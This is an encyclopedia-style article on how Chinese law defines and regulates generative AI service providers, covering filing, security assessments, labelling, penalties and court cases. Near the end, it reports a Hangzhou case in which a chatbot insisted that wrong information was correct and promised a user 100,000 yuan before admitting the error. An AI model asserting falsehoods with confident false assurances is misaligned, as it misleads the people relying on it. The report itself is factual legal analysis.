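# The generative AI service provider (生成式人工智能服务提供者) in Chinese law

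## Who counts as a provider

In Chinese law, a generative AI service provider (生成式人工智能服务提供者) is an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China. The term comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. Most of the duties in the Measures' 24 articles fall on the provider, from handling training data to reporting illegal content.

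The definition covers quite different businesses. DeepSeek is a provider that trains its own models, runs a chatbot on them and sells access to them through an API (an application programming interface, which lets other companies' software call the models). A start-up whose public app forwards each question to DeepSeek's API and shows the reply is also a provider, with the same formal duties, although it has never seen the training data. Whether one category can suit both has been a recurring problem since the term was introduced.

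### The regulators and the rank of their rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办, CAC) is the lead regulator for generative AI. It regulates online content and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace. Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which writes the tests that companies use in security assessments. On 13 January 2026, TC260 released four draft practice guides for comment, including general guidance on the security of AI applications, according to Han Kun Law Offices' monthly list of new rules, *新法规目录* (2026).

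In China, the national legislature passes laws, the State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations under them, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which must comply with both. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, as are most of China's other AI rules, which *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) places under three general statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. China had no statute devoted to AI in January 2026, when *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) reviewed a related draft.

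Because the Interim Measures are only departmental rules, under China's Legislation Law they may not add to anyone's duties without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Most penalties also come from higher-ranking legislation, since under Article 21 the agencies apply existing statutes. Where those contain no penalty, the agencies can only issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct, or order the service suspended if the provider refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious.

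Chinese regulators usually place duties on whoever offers a service. A platform must check its users' identities, monitor their posts, and remove and report banned material, so that the regulator can deal with one company instead of millions of people. The CAC (国家网信办) extended this method to AI in its rules on recommendation algorithms, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). The rules apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to provide an internet information service in mainland China, and they already treated algorithms that generate content as recommendation algorithms.

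### The wording of Articles 2 and 22

The Chinese text of the Interim Measures, 国家网信办's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), has one half of the definition near the front and the other half near the end. Article 2 sets the scope. The Measures apply to the use of generative AI technology to provide the public in mainland China with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. The article calls these "generative AI services". Article 22 then defines three terms:

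- *Generative AI technology* means models, and related technology, that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video.
- A *provider* (提供者) is an organisation or individual that uses this technology to provide generative AI services, including by supplying a programmable interface or by similar means.
- A *user* (使用者) is an organisation or individual that uses a generative AI service to generate content.

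The definition applies regardless of who trained the model or whether the provider is a company. A student who puts a chatbot online for strangers meets it. The definition also expressly covers a firm that supplies its model through an API, provided the firm is offering a service to the public.

Under Article 2, the Measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes, industry bodies and public cultural institutions that develop or apply generative AI without offering a generative AI service to the mainland public. A bank can therefore adapt a model for its own analysts without becoming a provider. The exclusion depends on the meaning of "public" (公众), which the Measures do not define. Article 2 also provides that any separate state rules on using generative AI for news publishing, film production and artistic creation take precedence.

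### Services from abroad and foreign investors

The 2021 algorithm rules cover services provided *in* mainland China, while the Interim Measures cover services provided *to* the public there, which makes the audience's location decisive. 贾 and 龙 read very similar wording the same way in their review of the December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI companions. They noted that the draft does not limit providers to Chinese entities or to legal persons, and that its natural meaning can include a service that reaches the mainland from outside.

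Article 20 of the Interim Measures removes most of the doubt about whether the rules cover generative AI services from outside the mainland. If such a service breaches the law or the Measures, the CAC must notify the relevant institutions to take technical and other necessary measures against it, which in practice can mean blocking. Blocking is applied to the connection, so the CAC does not need the foreign developer's cooperation.

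A mainland firm that builds a public chatbot on a foreign model is itself a provider. Article 7 requires providers to use foundation models "with lawful sources", but the Measures do not specify whether or when a foreign model qualifies.

Article 23 requires a provider to hold any licence its service needs under a law or State Council regulation, and requires foreign-invested generative AI services to comply with foreign investment legislation. The article itself does not limit foreign ownership. Any such limit would be in the investment rules or the telecoms licensing rules.

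### From three roles to two

China had rules for AI-generated media before the Interim Measures. The CAC and two ministries issued the deep synthesis provisions in late 2022. These came into force on 10 January 2023, according to the editor's note to Creemers (2022), *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, seven months before the Interim Measures did. "Deep synthesis" (深度合成) is the older legal category for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes.

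Those provisions distinguish three roles. The provider offers the deep synthesis service, the technical supporter (技术支持者) supplies technical support for it, and the user makes or spreads information with it. If a company licenses a face-swapping model to an app maker, the company is a technical supporter and the app maker is the provider. Both must keep training data secure, and 解 and colleagues point out that both must also file their algorithms with the regulator if the service can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The duty to label synthetic content, however, falls on the provider.

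The Interim Measures do not use the deep synthesis provisions' term "technical supporter", and Article 22 defines only the provider and the user. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because Article 12 refers providers to the deep synthesis provisions for the labelling of images and video, so the drafters knew the older rules. Article 22's wording on programmable interfaces brings much of what the older term covered under the definition of provider. Because the deep synthesis provisions remain in force, a company that sells API access can be a technical supporter under them and a provider under the Interim Measures for the same product.

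One argument for the change is that the developer of a large language model has far more control over what the model writes than most of its customers do. Under the old scheme, the developer could have been treated as having only a supporting role, while a small app maker was responsible for the output. The Measures bring the developer fully under the rules by widening the term "provider", but the term no longer distinguishes a developer from its customers.

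### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC alone published the first draft on 11 April 2023. Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) compares that draft with the final text, and several of the changes concern who counts as a provider.

The April draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI "products" to serve the mainland public, so a laboratory had reason to worry that development itself might bring it within the rules. The final Article 2, issued in July, drops "developed", refers to technology and services instead of "products", and adds the exclusion for research and internal use, which a laboratory could cite.

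The April draft defined the provider in Article 5, in a sentence that also made the provider responsible, as producer, for whatever the product generated. The definition included those who, through an API, "support others" in generating content themselves. This wording is close to the older idea of the technical supporter, because it treats the API seller as helping a customer who generates the content. In July the drafters moved the definition to Article 22 and the content responsibility to Article 9, and they rewrote the API clause so that the seller *provides* a generative AI service through its interface.

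The duties became lighter between the April draft and the final text in July. The draft made the provider answer for the legality of the sources of all pre-training data and guarantee the data's truth and accuracy. The final text calls for "effective measures" to improve truth and accuracy. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat an offending output, and it allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The final text has neither the deadline nor a fine of its own. Cai (2023), in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, concluded that the final duties were more restrained and the tone more encouraging. That is fair as to how heavy the duties are, but the two texts differ much less on who bears them. Both treat the API seller and the chatbot company as one kind of party.

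### Five parties under the definition

Suppose firm A trains a model and sells API access to it. Firm B builds a public chatbot on A's API. Firm C uses the same API for a tool that only its own staff can open. Person D types prompts into B's chatbot. Lab E publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for others to download and run, but operates no service. All five are in mainland China.

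| Party | Status under the Interim Measures | Ground in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Provider, if its API serves the public | Article 22 expressly includes supply by API |
| Firm B | Provider | It uses the technology to offer a public service; training a model is not a condition |
| Firm C | Not a provider | Article 2 excludes internal use |
| Person D | User | Article 22 |
| Lab E | Probably not a provider | It develops a model but offers no service to the public |

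A's status is hard to determine because the definitions are circular. An API seller is a provider only when it supplies a "generative AI service", which Article 2 defines as a service to the public. If anyone can open an account with A and pay, A's customers look like the public. If A sells only to C, under one negotiated contract, no member of the public uses the model, and neither company is a provider on the plain wording. If A sells only to B, A could be read as serving a single business or as serving the public through B. The second reading seems better, because most API customers are businesses and software developers, and the clause on interfaces would rarely apply if sales to them never counted.

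Like A, B is plainly a provider, but it is also A's user because it uses A's service to generate content. Article 9 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to sign a service agreement with users who register, so A must have an agreement with B, and B must have one with D.

In C's case, it is unclear who counts as staff. Contractors are probably close enough to employees, but franchisees, dealers or clients with a login are less clearly so. The Measures don't specify a number of people or type of relationship at which an internal tool becomes a public one. D's status can change too, because individuals can be providers. If D builds a bot and opens it to strangers, D has begun to offer a service.

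The exclusion in Article 2 supports Lab E's case that it is not a provider. Weights are not generated text or images, and the person who downloads and runs them produces the content. However, Article 22 mentions supply through interfaces "or similar means", and a regulator who wanted to reach open releases could cite those words. The regulator would still have to show that E provides a *service*. Few large developers stay in E's position for long. Moonshot AI released its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as open source in July 2026, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心. But the company also runs the Kimi chatbot, which by itself makes it a provider.

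### Training duties for firms that trained nothing

The main criticism of the definition is that it gives firms like B duties they may be unable to meet. Article 7 requires "the provider" to use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to improve the quality of the data. Article 8 requires it to write clear rules for annotators, the people who tag or grade data so that a model can learn from it, and to train them and check samples of their work. Under Article 19, it must also explain the sources, scale and types of its training data to inspectors who ask. B did none of the training or annotation. It may have no way to find out how A did this work, and A may regard that information as a trade secret.

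One reply is to read the articles as conditional. Article 7 requires providers to carry out training-data processing lawfully, which makes sense only for a provider that carries out some. The contrast with the April draft supports this reading, since the draft made the provider responsible for the data's origins no matter who collected them. The reading fits Article 8 less well. Article 8 applies when annotation takes place during the development of the technology, but it places the duty on "the provider" without requiring that the provider be the developer, so exempting B means reading that requirement into the article.

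Even on the generous reading, B still has one duty under Article 7. The July text added foundation models to the things that must have a lawful source, a requirement that is most useful for providers that take their model from somebody else. This suggests that the drafters had firms like B in mind and expected them to choose their supplier carefully. B can use its contract with A to obtain information and promises about the training data, though a small customer may not get much from a large developer.

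Another response is to accept the criticism but address it outside the definition. Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for supervision by category and grade, and Article 16 requires the agencies to write corresponding rules or guidelines, which leaves room for lighter treatment of firms that only call a model. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued in 2023 for layered rules that treat foundation models, specialised models and the services built on them separately. Practice has moved some way in this direction. Local CAC offices now run a lighter registration procedure for applications that call a model already on file, and courts have begun to treat firms that only call a model differently from developers.

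### The 2026 draft revision

On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the Internet Information Services Measures for a second round of comment. The current Measures, a State Council regulation one rank above the Interim Measures, date from 2000, according to 新华网's *事关互联网信息服务 国家网信办再次公开征求意见* (2026). According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the draft would expand them from 27 articles to 94 and bring together duties from dozens of separate rules, including those on generative AI.

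The draft has a new part on "intelligent information services" (智能信息服务), meaning internet information services that use AI, and places duties on the "intelligent information service provider". 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a state television report, says this provider would have to manage AI-generated content by technical and human means, and those that offer generation services would have to label the output. Nobody could maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels. The new term is wider than "provider" in the Interim Measures, because the same part also restricts recommendation algorithms. 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) also reports a ban on forcing people to use intelligent services and stronger measures against major AI safety risks.

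These accounts describe duties for the party that offers the service and mention no separate role for the company that trained the model. However, the draft in 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) includes a general provision, Article 30, that would forbid anyone to provide data, technology, tools or other help to a person they know to be spreading banned information or disrupting online services in breach of the regulation. A model developer could break this rule without being a provider, but only if it had that knowledge, so the duty is much narrower than those in the Interim Measures.

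For most companies, the revision would do more to raise the legal rank of existing duties than to add new ones. 射手矢, 森脇 and colleagues (2026), in *China Legal Update*, think its AI provisions would bring recent AI regulation into the basic framework for internet services. The comment period closed on 2 August, and their newsletter of 27 August still listed the revision as a draft. A statute could go further than either text and redefine the parties. On 31 July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on an AI Law, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

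## Filing, registration and the security assessment

A generative AI service in mainland China usually has to complete one of two procedures before it opens to the public. Filing (备案) goes up to the national CAC and includes a security assessment of the training data and the model's output. Registration (登记) is a shorter procedure, run by local CAC offices, for applications that directly call a model already on file. The regulator distinguishes between a developer and its API customers through these procedures, because the Interim Measures do not make that distinction.

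### The trigger in Article 17

Both procedures are based on Article 17 of the Interim Measures. It requires providers whose services have "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力) to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

The Measures, the algorithm rules and the deep synthesis provisions all leave the phrase undefined. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by the Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), therefore turns to rules on security assessments that the CAC and the police ministry issued in 2018. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for expression or can move people to take part in a particular activity.

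A person's private exchange with a chatbot does not obviously fit that list, but 解 and 赵 advised companies to read the phrase broadly. In their experience, a service could qualify if it was fairly open to unspecified users or let people comment or post. They warned that a test version might count as public once it had enough testers.

Their advice dates from the week after the Measures took effect, but later practice supports it. The CAC's list of filed services now includes AI features on phones, which people use for private tasks such as rewriting a message. The developer of an ordinary public chatbot should assume that Article 17 applies.

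### Two filings for one service

The only filing in Article 17 is the algorithm filing, which a company completes in the CAC's online system. The company enters details about itself, the algorithm and the product, and attaches a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. Under the 2021 rules, it has ten working days from the start of the service to file, so it can do so after the launch. The CAC then has 30 working days to process the filing. In 2023, 解 and 赵 wrote that this usually took two to three months because companies often had to supply more material.

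The CAC runs a separate generative AI service filing, in which it reviews the training data, the model and its safeguards. The agency cites the Interim Measures as its authority, although Article 17 does not mention a filing by that name. The most likely basis is the article's duty to conduct a security assessment. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), technical document TC260-003, requires providers to conduct the assessment when they file and to submit the report. If so, the CAC uses this filing to collect the assessments that Article 17 requires.

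Lawyers at Fangda Partners call the result "dual filing". Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, give the example of a product with a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. They assign the search and ranking parts to the algorithm filing and the generative part to the generative AI filing. However, the generative algorithm needs both filings, because Article 17 requires an algorithm filing for generative services too. Yin and colleagues also write that generative algorithms must go to the central CAC.

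### How a provider files

The provider of the service is the applicant. A foreign group can apply through a mainland company, as Apple did through Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). The application goes to the CAC office in the provider's province and, unlike the algorithm filing, is made offline. An unofficial guide, 智情日参团队's *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), lists six documents:

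- an application form for launching the service
- the provider's security self-assessment report
- the model's service agreement
- the rules for data annotators
- the list of blocked keywords
- the set of test questions

Much of the testing takes place before the provider applies. Under TC260-003, the provider can assess its own service or hire an outside body. A self-assessment needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of the legal part of the assessment. Officials could use the keyword list and the test questions to repeat parts of the assessment themselves.

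The local office takes the application, but the service completes its filing with the national CAC, which publishes the results in batches. Apple's filing number begins with "Shanghai-", according to 快科技's *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026). The CAC's (国家网信办) notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires live apps and features to show the name of the model they use and a filing number or "go-live number" (上线编号), either prominently or on the product's details page.

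### What registration spares an API customer

Under the same notice, registration is only for applications and functions that directly call a filed model's capabilities "through an API or other means". The local CAC office handles the whole procedure. According to 智情日参团队, the application includes information about the applicant and a description of the generative AI service it calls. The guide's description does not mention annotation rules, a keyword list or test questions.

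In the earlier example, firm B's chatbot runs on firm A's API. If A has filed its model, B can register without documenting training it did not do. This partly answers the criticism that the Interim Measures give API customers duties they cannot perform. However, B is still a provider, and registration does not release it from its duties once the service is running.

The procedure also makes B dependent on A, since B cannot register an app that calls an unfiled model. The word "directly" is also ambiguous. A company that adds only an interface and some instructions to the model clearly qualifies for registration. If a company trains the model further on its own data, A's test results may no longer apply to the version the public uses, so a full filing would be safer.

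### The standards behind the assessment

TC260-003 was the first detailed text for the assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, said it set a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. Its English translation is *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports the management of filings, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

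Both standards define a "service provider" in the same words, as any person or organisation that offers generative AI through an interactive interface, an API or something similar. Like Article 22 of the Interim Measures, they put chatbot companies and API sellers in one category. They also address their training-data rules to "service providers" in general.

A company that did no training can avoid this problem under the older document, TC260-003, which allows an assessor to mark a clause "not applicable" and give the reason. Such a clause does not count against the overall result. GB/T 45654-2025 has no equivalent option. Some of its checks apply only if the provider uses a certain kind of data, but most items can only be marked "compliant" or "non-compliant".

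The assessment revolves around 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other banned content, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The others are commercial violations (five), harm to other people's rights (seven) and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information (two). The main figures have changed little since 2024:

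| Item | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 (current) |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Barred if over 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same limit, on a random sample |
| Manual check of training data | 4,000 items from the whole set, at least 96% acceptable | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on), at least 96% |
| Automated check of training data | 10% of the whole set, at least 98% acceptable | 10% of each type, at least 98% |
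| Keyword list | 10,000 entries | 10,000 entries |
| Bank of output questions | 2,000 | 2,000, covering every content type and language offered |
| Output test | Three rounds of 1,000 questions (staff, keywords, classifier), at least 90% acceptable in each | Two rounds of 1,000 (staff, automated tools), at least 90% in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500, at least 95% refused | Same |
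| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500, at most 5% refused | Same |

Providers should update the keyword list weekly and the question banks monthly. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and banned-content risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. The question bank for testing outputs needs at least 50 questions on each of those 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks.

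The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass the assessment by making the model refuse everything about politics.

Of the figures in the table, only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for output appear in the main text of the current standard. The others come from an appendix of reference methods. The standard also requires a new assessment after every important model update. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the translation, doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced when Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

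### Building on an unfiled model

TC260-003 requires a provider that builds on another company's foundation model to use one that has completed filing. This rule put indirect pressure on developers that the Interim Measures do not cover. Lab E, which only publishes model weights, may have no duty to file, but a provider that followed TC260-003 could not build a public service on Lab E's model until someone had filed it.

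GB/T 45654-2025 contains no such clause. A provider could now try to file a service built on an unfiled model and assess the whole system itself. It would still need a model with a "lawful source" under Article 7 of the Interim Measures, and it could not use registration. A foreign model hosted abroad would face further difficulty because, according to Yin and colleagues, the CAC reviews products more cautiously when they depend on foreign software services or overseas infrastructure.

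### A worked example of the output test

Suppose firm A is testing a chatbot that handles only Chinese text. It writes a bank of 2,000 questions, draws 1,000 at random, and has its staff check the chatbot's answers. They find one of the 31 risks in 63 answers, so the pass rate is 93.7%. A then draws another 1,000 questions and checks the answers with keywords and a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories). These tools flag 108 answers, so the pass rate is 89.2%. A fails because both checks must reach 90%.

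A retrains the model to be more cautious and repeats both checks. The staff now find 48 bad answers and the tools flag 70, so the rates are 95.2% and 93%. The model refuses 291 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, above the minimum of 285. But it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions that it should answer, above the maximum of 15, so A has made it too cautious and must adjust it again.

Chance can affect the result too. If a model would answer 89% of a 2,000-question bank acceptably, it would still score at least 90% on about one in eleven random draws of 1,000 questions. The standard does not limit repeat draws, and A chose the questions.

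### The number of filings and registrations

The CAC's totals have grown quickly. The figures below for 2023 and 2024 come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), and those for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The August 2026 count is from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October count is from the CAC's notice. The registration total for 2024 is the 2025 total minus the registrations added in 2025.

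| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2023 | 64 | not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, 497 services completed filing and 520 applications completed registration. The gap was widest in September and October, with 133 filings and 224 registrations. More of the new entries now come from companies that call someone else's model than from companies that file their own service. The totals count services and applications, so a company with several products can appear several times.

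### Phone makers as providers

On 15 July 2026 the CAC published a list of seven generative AI services that run on phones. According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), they were the first models tailored to smartphones that the CAC had cleared. 新浪网's *上线在即？Apple智能完成生成式人工智能服务备案* (2026) lists them as Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI, one service each from Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi, and a "Nubia Doubao" phone model. Three more on-device phone services followed in September and October.

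In these entries the device maker is the provider, even when another company contributed the model. Doubao is a ByteDance product, but Caixin lists the phone maker Nubia as the company that secured approval. 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reports that Apple trained a language model for China with Alibaba's support, and Alibaba has said that its Qwen models will be part of Apple Intelligence there. But the filing is in the name of Apple's Shanghai company.

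Apple filed the service instead of only registering it as an application that calls Qwen. It probably did so because it trained its own model and because the service runs on the phone, where a customer can use it without connecting to another company's servers.

Unlike TC260-003, the current standard has a clause on such services. It requires the provider to have users activate the service through an official channel. The provider must also screen output on the device with keywords or similar tools, keep safety logs, and send updates when the device is online. These tasks fall to whoever controls the phone's software, so the device maker is a sensible choice of provider.

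Apple's filing also covers particular devices. The company completed the filing for phones on 8 July, according to 快科技, and the Shanghai CAC announced on 9 November that tablets and laptops had been added. Some features became available in a test version on 4 November, and 凤凰网 reports that Apple plans a full release with iOS 27.3 in December.

### Whether filing is a licence in practice

A filing normally puts information on record with an authority, while a licence gives permission to act. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow departmental rules, such as the Interim Measures, to create a licence, so if the generative AI filing is in substance a licence, it needs a basis in higher-ranking legislation.

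The wording of the Measures supports the CAC's position. Article 17 does not require approval, and licences are covered separately in Article 23. TC260-003 also lets a provider submit a report with the overall result "partially meets the requirements" if it explains each failure, so a failed clause does not automatically prevent a filing.

In practice, companies and journalists treat the filing as permission. Caixin called the July list "regulatory approval", and China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reported Apple's Tim Cook using similar language. The filing process is stronger evidence than press wording. 凤凰网 reports that companies must file before launch, and 智情日参团队 describe applications being sent back repeatedly for revision. Yin and colleagues add that the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially those with many users or illegal content.

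On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures were in force, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. The store's explanation, as 解 and 赵 quote it, referred to the deep synthesis provisions and a licence from the industry ministry, so this often-cited example is weaker than it looks.

Local subsidies can support either side. According to 智情日参团队, Wuhan's Hongshan district offers 1 million yuan for each filed model, and Hangzhou's Xihu district offers up to 500,000 yuan for a filing with the national CAC. Governments that pay for filings want more of them, but they are unlikely to pay this much for the mere submission of a form, so they seem to regard a completed filing as an achievement. The rising totals don't settle the question either, because the CAC's notice does not disclose how many applications failed or how many companies gave up.

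On balance, the generative AI filing works as prior approval, even though the law calls it a filing. A company with its own model cannot safely launch to the public until the CAC has accepted the application. The case for treating registration as prior approval is weaker, because the local office deals with a model that has already been through the national procedure.

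## Duties while the service runs, and liability for its output

Once a service is open, most of its provider's duties under the Interim Measures arise from a particular event, such as a complaint or an inspection. Two duties apply all the time. Article 4 lists content the service may not generate, and Article 9 gives the provider "content producer responsibility" for the service's output.

### Banned content and the content producer

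Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene, or "false and harmful". The ban applies to users as well as providers. The article also requires effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. The ban is therefore absolute, while the duty to improve accuracy is only a duty of effort. Courts have relied on a similar distinction in disputes over hallucinations (false statements invented by a model).

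Content producer responsibility (网络信息内容生产者责任) comes from CAC rules on online content that took effect in March 2020. Those rules distinguish producers, who must not make illegal content, from platforms, whose main duty is to manage other people's posts. Article 9 gives the provider the producer's responsibility. In the earlier example, where firm B runs a chatbot on firm A's API, B cannot escape responsibility for the chatbot's illegal output by blaming the user's prompt or A's model.

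### What sets off the other duties

| Event | What the provider must do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The service opens | State whom and what it is for, and take steps against minors' over-reliance or addiction | 10 |
| A user registers | Sign a service agreement that sets out both sides' rights and duties | 9 |
| A user enters information | Protect inputs and usage records, and collect no unnecessary personal information | 11 |
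| A person asks to see, correct or delete their data | Deal with the request promptly | 11 |
| A member of the public complains | Offer an easy complaints channel with published steps and time limits, and report the result | 15 |
| The provider finds illegal content | Stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the cause and report to the authorities | 14 |
| The provider finds a user breaking the law | Warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report | 14 |
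| Inspectors ask questions | Explain the training data, annotation rules and algorithm, and give technical help | 19 |

Article 14 lists retraining the model as one way to correct the cause of illegal output. A can retrain its model, but B usually cannot. The article also allows "other measures", so B could plausibly comply by blocking certain prompts, filtering replies or changing supplier. A's model would still have the fault, and other apps that call it could produce the same content.

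When a user breaks the law, Article 14 requires the provider to act according to both the law and the service agreement. A provider whose terms include no right to suspend service may therefore have trouble justifying a suspension. The provider must also keep records of the violation, but Article 11 prohibits it from illegally retaining inputs that identify users.

Article 19 requires inspectors to keep trade secrets confidential. A may therefore have to give officials information about its training data that it would refuse to give B.

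### Labels that identify the provider

The detailed labelling rules are in measures that the CAC and three other agencies issued in March 2025, and in the national standard GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The labelling standard is mandatory, unlike the security standard GB/T 45654-2025.

Users can see or hear the first kind of label. A text label must state that AI generated or synthesised the content. On an image, the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the shorter side. On a video, the label must stay visible for at least two seconds. An audio file can instead carry the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code.

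The provider must also add a second label to the file's metadata (information stored with a file that viewers do not usually see). It records that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. When someone uploads the file to a social platform, the platform must check the metadata and add its own notice. The metadata can link an image to its provider after the image leaves the app, but a screenshot does not preserve the metadata.

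A user may ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider can agree if the service agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

The metadata has one field for the content's producer and another for the platform that spreads it, but no separate field for the model's developer. If B's app returns an image from A's model, the companies have to decide whose name goes in the producer field.

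### Human-like services

Separate measures on human-like interactive services, such as AI companions, have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft the CAC released in December 2025 focused on emotional dependence and emergencies. It required providers to remind users that they were talking to an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to kill or harm themselves, a person had to take over the conversation. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

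The company that runs the app can readily perform duties of this kind, even if it did not train the model. B can add a two-hour reminder without A's help, so placing the duty on the service provider causes fewer problems here than it does for duties about training data.

### Penalties and enforcement

Article 21 of the Interim Measures applies the fines set in other statutes, so the maximum depends on which statute the provider has broken. Network operators that neglected their duty to manage online information previously faced a maximum fine of 500,000 yuan. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added a tier of fines of up to 10 million yuan for violations with especially serious effects, according to 人民日报's *新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026). Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a serious data violation can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous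 year's turnover.

Officials also use ordinary data law against AI apps. 人民日报 describes a Beijing company whose app tracked which other apps users installed and removed, even when the company's app was not in use. The app also sought unnecessary access to phone storage when users uploaded AI avatars. The regulator ordered the company to correct the problems, warned it and fined it.

Enforcement campaigns reach many more services. In the first phase of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts, and the removal of more than 960,000 items of content.

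### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

Courts hearing private claims against providers have reasoned about fault in more detail. On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court gave the country's first judgment on copyright infringement by AI-generated content, according to Linklaters' *China: First AI output copyright infringement case*. The defendant ran a website with chat and image generation. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that users who typed "Ultraman", the name of a Japanese television hero, could get pictures of him.

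The defendant, like B, called another company's image model through an API. Although the defendant had not trained the model, the court treated it as a provider under the Interim Measures. The court held that the pictures infringed the rights of reproduction and adaptation. It also found the defendant at fault because the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringing other people's rights and did not label its pictures.

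The court awarded the claimant 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 it had asked for. It also ordered the defendant to prevent further infringing pictures, but refused to order it to delete Ultraman material from the training data, because the defendant had not trained the model. The court put an API customer in the same legal category as a developer, but limited the remedy to what the customer could control.

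Jiang and Wu object in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* that the court did not address whether the generated pictures could themselves have copyright. That question seems less important for liability, since a picture can copy a protected character whether or not it has its own copyright.

A separate Ultraman case in Hangzhou concerned a platform where users created and shared models that generated images of the character. According to Hogan Lovells, the court held the platform liable for contributing to the infringement because it had not taken reasonable care, although the court accepted that the platform had not directly made or distributed the images. An appeal court upheld the judgment.

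### Two hallucination cases

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he later showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed the model and ran the app.

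The court dismissed the claim. An AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding promise. The court also did not attribute the chatbot's offer to the company. It classified the output as a service rather than a product, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The user therefore had to show fault, which a claim over a defective product would not have required.

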